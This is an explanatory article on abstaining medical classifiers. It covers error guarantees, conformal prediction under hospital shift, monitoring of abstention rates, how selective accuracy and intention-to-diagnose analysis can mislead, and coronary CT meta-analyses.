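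A hospital can choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a limit, instead of one that restores the abstention rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a method for this called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR). Its inputs are a trained classifier, a confidence score, m cases with known answers, a limit r* on the error rate, and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding that limit.

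SGR sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the n cases above the threshold and the e errors among them, then calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. If the bound is below r*, SGR tries a lower threshold, so that the classifier makes predictions for more patients. Otherwise it tries a higher one. It stops after k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up. Dividing δ by k keeps the probability that the true error rate exceeds the bound at any of the k thresholds below δ.

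For Hospital A, with k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the 52 errors in 800 answers give an upper bound of about 9.1% on the error rate, compared with an observed rate of 6.5%. To guarantee 6.5%, the designers would have to make the classifier abstain on more patients.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on three collections of photographs, with δ = 0.001. In all 38 tests, the error rate on new images was below the requested limit. The share of images left unanswered varied widely:

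| Error limit | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | ImageNet (1,000 categories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 79% | 74% |
| 5% | 4% | 56% | 51% |
| 10% | Not needed | 40% | 35% |

The ImageNet column shows results for the better of two networks, with one guess per image. A clinic that asked for a 2% error rate on a hard task could end up reviewing three in four patients.

The guarantee applies only if later cases come from the same population as the m cases, so a bound of 9.1% calculated at Hospital A is not guaranteed to hold at Hospital B. The error rate at Hospital B happens to be under 9.1% with the old threshold, but it rises above 9.1% when the hospital restores the 20% cap.

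Hospital B would need diagnoses for some of its own patients to get a valid guarantee. If it tests only one threshold, chosen in advance, it can guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence after the classifier gives 59 answers with no mistakes. With three mistakes, it would need 153 answers in total. A classifier with a true error rate of 7.6% will rarely pass such a test unless the hospital raises the threshold.

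*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decisions by language models, makes better use of the diagnosed cases. It chooses a list of thresholds using one half of the data, then tests them on the other half from the strictest to the most permissive, stopping at the first failure. Because the order is fixed in advance, it doesn't have to divide δ among the tests. For the same counts from Hospital A, the bound would be about 8.1% instead of 9.1%. When the method detects a shift, it moves to a stricter threshold, letting the abstention rate rise to protect the error rate. This can still fail if the new cases look familiar but the model is confidently wrong about them.

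### Conformal prediction and exchangeable patients

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diagnoses. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains that, when there are two diagnoses to choose from, the set can contain either one alone, both, or neither. A set that contains both amounts to "don't know".

Suppose the designers want the set to contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. They take 199 patients with known diagnoses and calculate a misfit for each, such as one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. The 180th-smallest misfit becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a misfit no larger than the cutoff.

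The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the 199, meaning that all orderings of the 200 patients are equally probable. The misfit of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The set contains the true diagnosis if this misfit is among the lowest 180, which has a probability of at least 90%. Papers on conformal prediction call the probability that the set contains the true diagnosis "coverage", but "capture rate" is clearer because "coverage" could be mistaken for the share of patients who get an answer.

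With a capture rate of 90%, more than 10% of the answers can be wrong. A set with both diagnoses always contains the true one, so the misses are all among the other patients. If 20% of patients get both diagnoses, everyone else gets one, and the set leaves out the true diagnosis for 10% of all patients, then 10 of every 80 answers are wrong, or 12.5%.

Patients from a new hospital are usually not exchangeable with the old ones. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied four conformal methods to pancreatic cancers from a different cohort. The target capture rate was 95%, but the actual rates were between 78% and 85.3%. Reweighting one method for changed findings left its rate unchanged at 84.7%. The method with the highest capture rate gave every patient a single subtype, so it never answered "don't know" and was wrong for nearly 15% of patients.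 *Silent Failure of Conformal Risk Certificates Under Imaging-Site Shift* (2026) reports that a guarantee on missed blood vessels in retinal images also failed between databases from different cameras and populations.

Some conformal methods allow for a shift, but they require some information about it. The blog post *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) warns that there is no "knowledge-free" way around the problem. Even the most permissive method it discusses requires the designer to specify which shifts to protect against.

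Recalibrating with diagnosed patients from the new hospital is more dependable, since they should be exchangeable with its later patients. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a method that uses these diagnosed patients in two stages. It first selects the patients for whom the hospital can act on the classifier's answer while keeping errors within a chosen limit, such as 5%. For each remaining patient, it gives a specialist a shortlist of possible disease statuses that includes the true one at a chosen rate.

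### Refusing by likelihood ratio

A better confidence score would make the choice less painful, since the hospital would make fewer errors at any given abstention rate. Heng and Soh derive an ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Here p_c(x) is how common the findings x are among cases the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) is how common they are among cases it gets wrong. A threshold on the ratio of p_c(x) to p_w(x) accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right answers.

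Nobody knows the true ratio, so designers have to approximate it. The highest probability is a perfect substitute if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which they often aren't after a shift. The distance-based score from Heng and Soh approximates it another way:

$$s(x) = \log v(x) - \log u(x)$$

The distance from the new case to its nearby correctly classified training cases is u(x), and the distance to its nearby misclassified ones is v(x).

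Heng and Soh tested scores on ImageNet photographs and six altered or unusual versions, including sketches and corrupted images. For each score, they averaged the error rate among answered images over all coverage levels. The average was 8.4% when the score was the highest probability and 5.7% when it was the gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs. Adding the distance score to that gap reduced the average to 5.0%. On product reviews with a shift, the best combination lowered the average only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

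A hospital shouldn't expect the full improvement on a yes-or-no diagnosis. With only two answers, the gap and the highest probability rank patients in the same order, so any gain has to come from the distances. Adding distances to the highest probability reduced the average to 5.6% on the image collections, but these weren't medical and had many more than two categories. In the tests, covariate shift meant a change in the inputs with the share of each class unchanged, which excludes a change in prevalence like Hospital B's. The hospital also still has to use its own patients to choose a threshold for the new score.

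### Separate error limits for the sick and the healthy

Kalan and colleagues train two rules to keep errors on sick and healthy patients within separate limits. One rule marks patients who could be sick, and it must mark, say, 95% of the sick. The other marks patients who could be healthy, and it must mark 95% of the healthy. The classifier abstains on patients whom both rules mark, and training makes this group as small as possible.

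These limits can still hold at a hospital with a different prevalence. Hospital A's classifier calls 12 of all 200 sick patients healthy, or 6%, and 40 of all 800 healthy patients sick, or 5%. At Hospital B the figures are 30 of 500 and 25 of 500, again 6% and 5%. These denominators include patients who got no answer. Limits of 6% and 5% would therefore hold at both hospitals, even though the error rate among answered patients and the abstention rate are both higher at Hospital B. The limits would not hold if a new scanner changed how the disease looks.

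Kalan and colleagues tested the method on 310 patients with normal or abnormal spines, aiming for errors of at most 5% in each group. Their best version had errors of 4.7% and 5.4% and abstained on 26% of the test patients, compared with 35% for an older method. Each test set had only 93 patients, and the abstention rate varied by about 10 percentage points between random splits. On a larger dataset of simulated particle showers, the method abstained on 43% of cases, compared with 60% for the older one. None of the tests involved a shift, and the theory assumes that all cases come from one population. Even under that assumption, the theory allows each error rate to exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks with more training patients in that group.

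### What local patients without diagnoses can't settle

All the methods that don't use local diagnoses assume something about the shift. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that any such method must do so if it guarantees a capture rate for every class.

The proof compares two hypothetical hospitals whose patients have exactly the same findings, including a group with an unusual shadow on the scan. At one hospital the shadow is harmless, and at the other it is a form of the disease. Without diagnoses, the data from the two hospitals are identical, so any method must treat them the same way. To capture enough sick patients at the second hospital, the method has to list the disease as a possibility for people with the shadow. At the first hospital, it then needlessly gives no definite answer for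 healthy people with the shadow. More scans don't help, because they only show more precisely how common the shadow is.

The reweighted figures for Hospital B depend on such an assumption. The hospital's counts are also consistent with only about 333 of its patients being sick. In that case, reweighting by prevalence would still give an error rate of 7.6%, but the true rate would be 12.1%.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a framework called PQ learning that needs a weaker assumption. It uses diagnosed patients from the old population and undiagnosed patients from the new one. It can keep errors low on the new patients however much their findings have changed, as long as the same findings still lead to the same diagnosis. But it limits abstention only on the old population, so it could abstain on every patient at the new hospital. If the same findings no longer lead to the same diagnosis,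 Castro and colleagues see no clear solution. They say that correcting a change in how doctors assign diagnoses may require relabelling some of the data.

Han and colleagues also calculate how many diagnosed patients are enough. For K classes, their method needs at least

$$m = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

patients from each class before it can rule that class out for anybody. Here α is the allowed share of misses in each class, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With two classes, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is 42. Hospital B could find 42 sick and 42 healthy patients quickly. A screening programme with a prevalence of 2% would have to diagnose about 2,100 people to find 42 sick ones. This is only the minimum, and halving the error in the cutoffs takes about four times as many patients.

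Their experiments show that an overall capture rate can be misleading. When a classifier calibrated on clip art was tested on photographs of the same 65 kinds of object, the capture rate was 98% overall but 19% for the worst class. Using the clip art to set a separate cutoff for each class raised the lowest class rate to 86%. Separate cutoffs did not help when recordings of human movement came from a different sensor, where the capture rate was about 50% overall and almost zero for the worst class. The old data gave no way to tell in advance whether separate cutoffs would help.

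Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found the same problem in three models that match images to text. They calibrated the models on photographs from 1,000 classes and tested them on sketches. The overall capture rate was about 86%, close to the 90% target, but 10–12% of classes were below 70% and at least one was at zero. For one model, a class's capture rate on sketches had a correlation of only 0.14 with its accuracy on photographs. The correlation with its accuracy on sketches was 0.70, but measuring that accuracy requires labeled sketches.

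A repair that used unlabelled sketches brought the overall rate back to about 90% but left the worst class at zero. The worst class reached about 53% with 15 labelled sketches per class and 75% with a much larger labelled set. Sharma and Dutta also tried abstaining on every image whose set had more than five classes. This required no labels and gave a capture rate of 88–90% on the remaining images, but the models abstained on 26–53% of the images.

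### Monitoring the weekly rate

Whichever threshold a hospital chooses, it should keep counting abstentions, because its patients and equipment will change again. A simple method is a control chart, which factories use to track defective products. Each week, the hospital compares the share of abstentions among its n patients with the limits

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the expected rate. A result outside the limits is unlikely to be chance. With 250 patients a week and a true rate of 20%, a false alarm should occur about once in five or six years.

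The number of patients affects how quickly the chart detects a change. The last column shows the chance of an alarm in any one week if the true rate rises from 20% to Hospital B's 27.5%.

| Patients a week | Limits | Weekly chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0–32.0% | 13% |
| 250 | 12.4–27.6% | 51% |
| 500 | 14.6–25.4% | 86% |

A small clinic can combine several weeks of data. With 100 patients a week, an eight-week total has about a 98% chance of revealing the same change, but by then the clinic will have had two months of extra referrals. The limits also assume that patients are independent, so a clinic that sees its most difficult cases in the same week each month will get more false alarms.

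The expected rate p should come from the hospital's own first few months of data, since a threshold set on a limited sample may give a long-run rate of 22% or 18%. It should then stay fixed, because if the hospital updates p every month, a slow rise in the abstention rate may never cross the limits.

The chart can detect a change in prevalence, case mix or equipment if the change moves the overall abstention rate. It misses changes whose effects on that rate cancel out, which can happen when an assay drifts. Separate charts for positive and negative results will catch some of these, because a drift that leaves the abstention rate steady may still raise the share of positives. Charts for each scanner can reveal a fault that doesn't show in the overall rate.

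Automatic adjustments can also hide a shift. In simulations, Roschewitz and colleagues realigned the scores every week, separately for each scanner, using exams from the previous two weeks. This kept sensitivity and specificity in balance when a new scanner arrived or the image software changed. But an abstention rate calculated from realigned scores will stay near 20% even if the patient population changes, so the hospital should track the rate using the original scores. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that staff can look for other causes.

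None of these charts will show that the definition of the disease has changed or that the classifier is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of patient. To find such errors, the hospital needs diagnoses for some of the patients who received a prediction. Referred patients get a diagnosis anyway, but someone with a negative result may never have another test. If the hospital confirmed the diagnoses of 50 randomly chosen patients with predictions each month, it would have 600 after a year, enough to estimate an error rate of 7.6% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. With only one month's 50 patients, the standard deviation would be 3.7 points, too large to distinguish 7.6% from 10.6%.

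## Reporting accuracy on answered patients only

Selective accuracy is the share of a classifier's answers that are right. Patients on whom it abstains don't count. Pugnana and colleagues note that most comparisons of abstaining classifiers rely mainly on this kind of measure. At Hospital A, the classifier was right on 748 of the 800 patients it answered, a selective accuracy of 93.5%.

Accuracy on answered patients is the right kind of figure for a patient who has just received an answer, because they want to know how far to trust it, and the patients the classifier refused don't affect that. It also makes sense not to count an abstention as a wrong diagnosis, since a doctor who sees "don't know" can order another test, whereas a wrong answer may lead them to start the wrong treatment.

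A narrower figure would be more useful even to this patient, because 93.5% averages over positive and negative results. At Hospital A, 73% of positive results and 98% of negative results are correct.

People who haven't had the test yet, and hospitals deciding whether to buy the classifier, don't know which patients will get an answer, so the chance of getting no answer matters to them too.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
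|---|---|---|
| Right answers among answered patients | 748 of 800 (93.5%) | 670 of 725 (92.4%) |
| Right answers among all patients | 748 of 1,000 (74.8%) | 670 of 1,000 (67.0%) |
| Abstentions | 200 | 275 |

Selective accuracy is only 1.1 percentage points lower at Hospital B, but the share of all patients who get a right answer is 7.8 points lower, or 78 fewer per 1,000 patients. Extra abstentions account for 75 of these and extra errors for 3, so selective accuracy leaves out nearly all of the change.

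Leaving out the patients the classifier abstains on would matter less if their doctors always did as well as they would have without the classifier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* that selective prediction relies on this assumption. Selective accuracy can't test the assumption because it excludes those patients.

### Raising the figure by refusing more

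Withholding a group of answers raises selective accuracy whenever those answers are right less often than the rest. If the confidence score is useful, the least confident answers are right less often, so designers can raise selective accuracy just by raising the threshold. For example, the higher threshold considered earlier for Hospital B would raise its selective accuracy to Hospital A's 93.5%, but lower the share of all patients who get a right answer from 67.0% to 65.0%.

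*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* describes a mild case. A model classified 966 of 1,000 brain scans correctly. Withholding 18 answers raised its accuracy from 96.6% to 97.8% (960 of 982), although it gave six fewer correct answers. This was probably worthwhile, since the other 12 withheld answers were wrong, but readers can judge that only if they know how many answers the model withheld and how many of them were wrong.

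The possible gain grows quickly with the abstention rate. Suppose that a classifier would be right about a share p of all patients if it answered everyone, and that it answers a share c. The answered patients can't include more right answers than the classifier has, so

$$\text{selective accuracy} \le \min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

If a classifier would be correct on 70% of all patients but answers only 80% of them, its accuracy on the answered patients can be at most 87.5%. If it answers 70% or fewer, its accuracy could in principle reach 100%. Real classifiers fall short of these limits because their confidence scores don't rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

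Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use the limit to check whether a target is possible at all. They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients with diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000. The best model's first suggestion was right 4.6% of the time, so even if it answered only its best tenth of cases, its accuracy on them could not exceed 46%. They also tested Exomiser, a program that ranks possible disease genes from a patient's findings. Its first suggestion was right for 13.3% of these patients overall, and for 29.0% of the tenth with the largest gap between the first and second suggestions. Answering only that tenth would more than double Exomiser's reported accuracy, but would give a right answer for only 2.9% of all the patients.

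Comparing selective accuracy with the accuracy of a system that answers everyone can make an improvement look larger than it is. In *Selective classification with machine learning uncertainty estimates improves ACS prediction*, Garcia, Kitzmiller and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, in ambulance patients with chest pain or similar symptoms. They set its threshold to abstain on 20% of patients, but it abstained on 25% of later patients.

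| | All patients | Answered patients |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 94% |
| Specificity | 86% | 96% |
| Share with the syndrome | 18% | 16% |

Garcia and colleagues report that their model's sensitivity is 8 points higher than the best published result and its specificity is 23 points higher. But the earlier systems classified every patient, while this model abstained on a quarter of them. Abstaining accounts for half of the sensitivity gain and 10 points of the specificity gain. The model classified about 71% of all patients correctly when it could abstain, compared with 87% when it could not.

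### Which patients get no answer

The patients a classifier refuses are usually the hard ones. Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, tested a model that looks for bowel cancer that has spread to the liver. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83% on all 930 test patients and 86% on the 80% it was most certain about. On the other 20%, whose predictions would otherwise have been withheld, it was 51%, about the same as random guessing.

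The 95% confidence interval for that last figure is only 50% to 53%. With fewer than 200 patients, such a narrow interval suggests that the model gave nearly all of them the same diagnosis. Its scores were still somewhat informative, since a patient with metastases got a higher score than one without them 74% of the time. A different cutoff for these patients might have made some of the predictions usable.

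Refused patients also often have the rarer diagnosis. In the chest-pain study, the drop from 18% to 16% looks small, but it implies that the model answered for about 67% of the patients with the syndrome and 77% of those without it. Pugnana and colleagues measure this imbalance with a minority coefficient:

$$\text{minority coefficient} = \frac{\text{rare class's share of answered cases}}{\text{rare class's share of all cases}}$$

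A coefficient of 1 means that the classifier answers for patients in the rare class as often as for everyone else. At Hospital A, 120 of the 800 answered patients (15%) are sick, compared with 20% of all patients, so the coefficient is 0.75.

In the benchmark's seven data sets with a rare class, the coefficient fell below 0.5 for 11 of the 18 methods at 70% coverage. SelectiveNet had the lowest average, 0.375, so it answered for only about 26% of the rare class. At 99% coverage, its average was 0.946. The coefficient fell steadily for nearly all the methods as they abstained more, so raising the threshold to improve selective accuracy also removed the rare class faster than the common one.

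Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and that a typical sick patient's findings multiply the odds of disease by nine. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%, where the classifier is most uncertain. If a typical healthy patient's findings divide the odds by nine, the probability of disease falls to about 1%, and the classifier is almost certain. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the classifier abstains only on the sick patient, because most patients are healthy to begin with.

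Two methods in the benchmark, AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC, kept the coefficient between 0.99 and 1.05. Both abstain when the score for the rare class falls between two bounds. Designers set these bounds to preserve the classifier's ability to rank the two classes, and the bounds need not be centered on 50%.

Classifiers don't always abstain more often on the rare class. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of breast cancer screening in which a model was certain about 38% of exams. Cancer was slightly more common among those exams than among the uncertain ones (9.8 per 1,000 against 8.6), though the difference could be chance. In the lung nodule study, the program abstained more often on malignant nodules in the screening trial but more often on benign ones at the hospital. Evaluators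 therefore have to measure which class the classifier abstains on more often in each new group of patients.

When an imbalance exists, accuracy can improve mostly because of healthy patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images with unfamiliar resolutions rose from 68% to 85% when the classifier answered only the quarter of images it was most certain about. Within that quarter, it correctly identified 98.5% of normal images but only 61% of abnormal ones. The published figures imply that the quarter contained about a fifth of the abnormal images, and that the classifier correctly flagged only about 13% of all abnormal images. According to the paper, accuracy on answered cases is not directly comparable with accuracy on all cases.

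### Rare conditions that a classifier confidently misses

A classifier can also answer for patients with a rare condition and be wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients. One model, MedFuse, combines chest X-rays with patient records. It scored a randomly chosen patient with a condition higher than one without it 73.9% of the time, averaged over the conditions. When the model was allowed to abstain, the figure fell to 70.5%, averaged over the possible abstention thresholds. Part of the fall comes from extreme thresholds, at which the model answers for very few patients with some conditions.

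They blame the model's overconfidence about the rarer conditions. MedFuse's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points overall, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition. The 49-point figure is a poor measure of overconfidence because accurate probabilities can also produce a large value. If 7% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a probability of 7%, it is right on average but 93 points off for each patient who has the condition.

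Under a confidence threshold, a 7% probability of disease counts as 93% confidence that the patient is healthy. With a threshold of 0.85, the classifier would answer "healthy" for all these patients. It would miss every case of disease, yet its selective accuracy would be 93% and its abstention rate zero.

### Wider gaps between groups

Selective accuracy can also rise while a classifier gets worse for some group of patients. This is surprising because, as the Stanford AI Lab explains on its blog, wrong predictions come disproportionately from the groups with the lowest accuracy, so abstaining on likely errors should help those groups most.

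Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five collections of photographs, texts and chest X-rays. In each, a classifier could learn a misleading shortcut. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest drain. A classifier that relies on drains does badly on patients with fluid but no drain, who may still need treatment.

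Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the classifiers abstained more. In the worst-served group, the results varied:

- On pairs of sentences, where the task was to judge whether one follows from the other, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.
- On the chest X-rays and two other collections, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
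- On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair color, accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin M. Its size is the classifier's confidence, measured on a scale that starts at zero for a toss-up, and its sign is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the accuracy among answered cases is

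$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Raising τ removes both right and wrong predictions from the middle of the margin distribution, so accuracy on the answered patients depends on the two tails. Suppose three groups have bell-shaped distributions of margins, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy when everyone gets an answer | Accuracy with the threshold | Abstention rate |
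|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 48% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 62% |

The first group gains more than the second, and the third loses. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a family of symmetric distributions that includes this one, abstaining more raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. A group's accuracy can start below 50% even when the classifier does well on average, because a misleading shortcut produces confident mistakes.

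They also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse for the worst-served group. Training classifiers to be similarly accurate in every group before any abstention largely solved the problem, and abstaining then helped every group. But designers can use this method only if they know which group each training case belongs to, and they may not know that a shortcut exists.

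A low error rate in a group can be misleading, because the classifier may have refused most of that group. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) therefore reports each group's coverage beside its error rate. On bird photographs, with a target coverage of 80%, a common confidence score left the least-answered group's coverage 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Another score reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but added about 2 points to the overall error rate. On a second collection, switching scores added about 4 points to the error rate, and it didn't narrow the gap for one of the three models.

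These experiments used photographs, but medical studies also find that abstention is uneven across groups. In the Dutch screening study, the model was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, although cancers did not drop out of the answered group. Among Australians with negative amyloid scans, people over 80 had intermediate blood results far more often than people under 70. *Unequal Uncertainty (2025)* warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

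### Figures to report beside selective accuracy

A study that reports selective accuracy should give the abstention rate alongside it, both overall and by true diagnosis. At Hospital A, the breakdown would show that sick patients are more than twice as likely as healthy ones to be left out of the 93.5% figure. An intention-to-diagnose analysis keeps those patients in the calculation by counting abstentions as wrong answers.

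The study should also give coverage and accuracy for each relevant patient group, such as age bands or scanner types, with the number of patients used to calculate each figure. Sahoo and colleagues don't report an error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered cases. Even 25 is a low minimum, because if all 25 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still extends to about 13%.

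If a classifier makes a prediction before deciding whether to abstain, researchers should report how often the withheld predictions were right. In the brain-tumour study, only 6 of the 18 were right, so abstaining prevented 12 errors and withheld 6 correct predictions. If 17 had been right, the model would have sent 18 patients for review to avoid one error. To make this comparison, researchers need confirmed diagnoses for the refused patients. The doctors who make those diagnoses should not see the withheld predictions, which could influence their judgment.

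## Counting abstained patients as failures, referrals or costs

Selective accuracy leaves out the 275 Hospital B patients on whom the classifier abstained. To include them, an evaluator has to decide how to count an abstention. Depending on that decision, the same results give a sensitivity from 54% to 94%.

| How the evaluator counts an abstention | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 270 of 300 (90%) | 400 of 425 (94.1%) |
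| As a wrong answer (intention-to-diagnose) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| As a positive result | 470 of 500 (94%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| As a negative result | 270 of 500 (54%) | 475 of 500 (95%) |

Hospital A has the same percentages, because the two hospitals differ only in prevalence. A reader could not tell from these figures that the abstention rate rose from 20% to 27.5%.

### What happens to the patient in each case

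Excluding abstentions suits a test that the clinic can repeat. If a laboratory spoils a blood sample, it takes another one, and the patient gets a result a day later. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, accept exclusion in this situation. Hospital B's situation is different because the classifier would normally abstain again given the same data.

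Counting an abstention as a positive result suits a hospital that refers everyone without a clear negative. Many heart clinics do this with coronary CT angiography, a scan of the heart's arteries, by sending patients for further tests when part of the scan is unreadable. *Calcium scoring* studied 4,120 patients who had this scan. Further testing was recommended for 30% of them, 26% because an artery was narrowed by more than half and 4% only because part of the scan was unreadable.

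At Hospital B, this policy would miss only the 30 sick patients with a negative result, so its sensitivity is 94%. It would also send 100 healthy patients for follow-up, 75 of them because of an abstention. The policy is little use when abstentions are very common. *Diagnostic performance of quantitative coronary artery disease assessment using computed tomography* describes 100 patients awaiting a heart valve replacement, 84 of whom had at least one unreadable stretch of artery. Counting those stretches as possible disease gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 11.4%, so the scan would have spared only 8 of the 100 patients a further test.

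Counting an abstention as a negative prediction makes sense for a program that only raises alarms. If a sepsis program pages a doctor when it predicts sepsis and otherwise does nothing, an abstention has the same effect as a negative prediction. At Hospital B, such a program would raise no alarm for 230 of the 500 sick patients.

The same test can need both rules. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Tests Assessing Ligamentous Injury*, a review of physical examinations for ankle injuries, counts borderline results as negative, but counts a result as positive if pain or swelling made the examination impossible, because that would make a clinician suspect an injury more strongly.

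Intention-to-diagnose analysis counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient is sick and as a false positive if the patient is healthy. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend it because leaving out unclear results can limit a study to an unrepresentative group of clear-cut cases. The name comes from intention-to-treat analysis in drug trials, which keeps patients in their assigned group even if they stop taking the drug.

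No hospital could treat patients this way, because it would have to send the sick ones home and treat the healthy ones when all of them had received the same "don't know". The 54% is still meaningful as the share of sick patients whom the classifier identifies without help. If Hospital B doesn't change the classifier's other answers, the combined process will have a sensitivity of at least 54% and a specificity of at least 80%, whatever the hospital does with the 275 patients.

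### Unreadable heart scans in 26 studies

The best-known evidence on how much the counting rule matters comes from coronary CT. Schütz's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, is based on a 2012 *BMJ* paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. Schütz searched for studies that compared the scan with conventional angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a catheter, and found 120 eligible studies with 10,287 patients. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate the results both with and without the unreadable scans.

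| Pooled result | Unreadable scans excluded | Intention-to-diagnose |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. It is meant to show how many times more common a positive result is among sick patients than among healthy ones. The negative likelihood ratio is the same comparison for negative results, so a value near zero means a negative result is strong evidence against disease.

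Schütz concludes that intention-to-diagnose analysis gives a more realistic picture of a test's clinical potential. This is reasonable for sensitivity, if the question is how many sick patients the scan identifies without further tests. It is less reasonable for the likelihood ratios. At Hospital B, 54% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones got a positive result, so the true ratio is 10.8. Intention-to-diagnose analysis gives 54% divided by 20%, or 2.7, because it counts as false positives 75 healthy patients who did not get a positive result. At a prevalence of 50%, a ratio of 2.7 would mean that 73% of positive results are right, when 92% actually are. Excluding the abstentions gives a ratio of 15.3, which is too high, but the 94% it predicts is much closer.

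Most of the fall from 9.1 to 4.4 probably comes from counting unreadable scans as positive, even though nobody received a positive result from them. So the fall doesn't mean that doctors should trust a positive heart scan half as much as they thought.

### Treating abstentions as missing data

Ma and colleagues object to intention-to-diagnose analysis more generally. They treat an unreadable scan as missing data and ask how accurate the test would have been if every scan had been readable. Excluding the unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity if the scans are "missing at random", which here means that among patients with the same true condition, the chance of an unreadable scan doesn't depend on what the scan would have shown. That chance may still differ between patients who are sick and patients who aren't.

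They tested the methods on simulated data where this assumption held. The simulated test had a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, and 10% of its results were missing. Excluding the missing results gave almost exactly the true values. Intention-to-diagnose analysis underestimated sensitivity by 12.6% and specificity by 11.9%, giving estimates of about 61% and 79%. Its 95% confidence intervals for specificity never contained the true value.

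Exclusion can still distort the prevalence. When 20% of healthy patients and 10% of sick ones had missing results, the remaining patients were sicker than the whole group, and exclusion overestimated the prevalence by 9.6%. Ma and colleagues therefore built a model that estimates prevalence from all the patients and sensitivity and specificity from those with a result. They applied it to the same 26 heart studies:

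| How the analysis counts unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data, using the model | 98.0% | 87.5% | 7.8 |
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% | 7.8 |
| As positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 4.1 |
| As negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 8.4 |
| As wrong | 91.7% | 76.2% | 3.8 |

The figures for exclusion and for intention-to-diagnose differ slightly from those in the thesis because Ma and colleagues used a different statistical model to pool the studies.

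For a clinic that sends patients with unreadable scans for further tests, the row that counts them as positive is the most useful. In that row, sensitivity stays at 98% and only specificity falls. Unreadable scans in such a clinic cause unnecessary follow-up tests but not missed disease.

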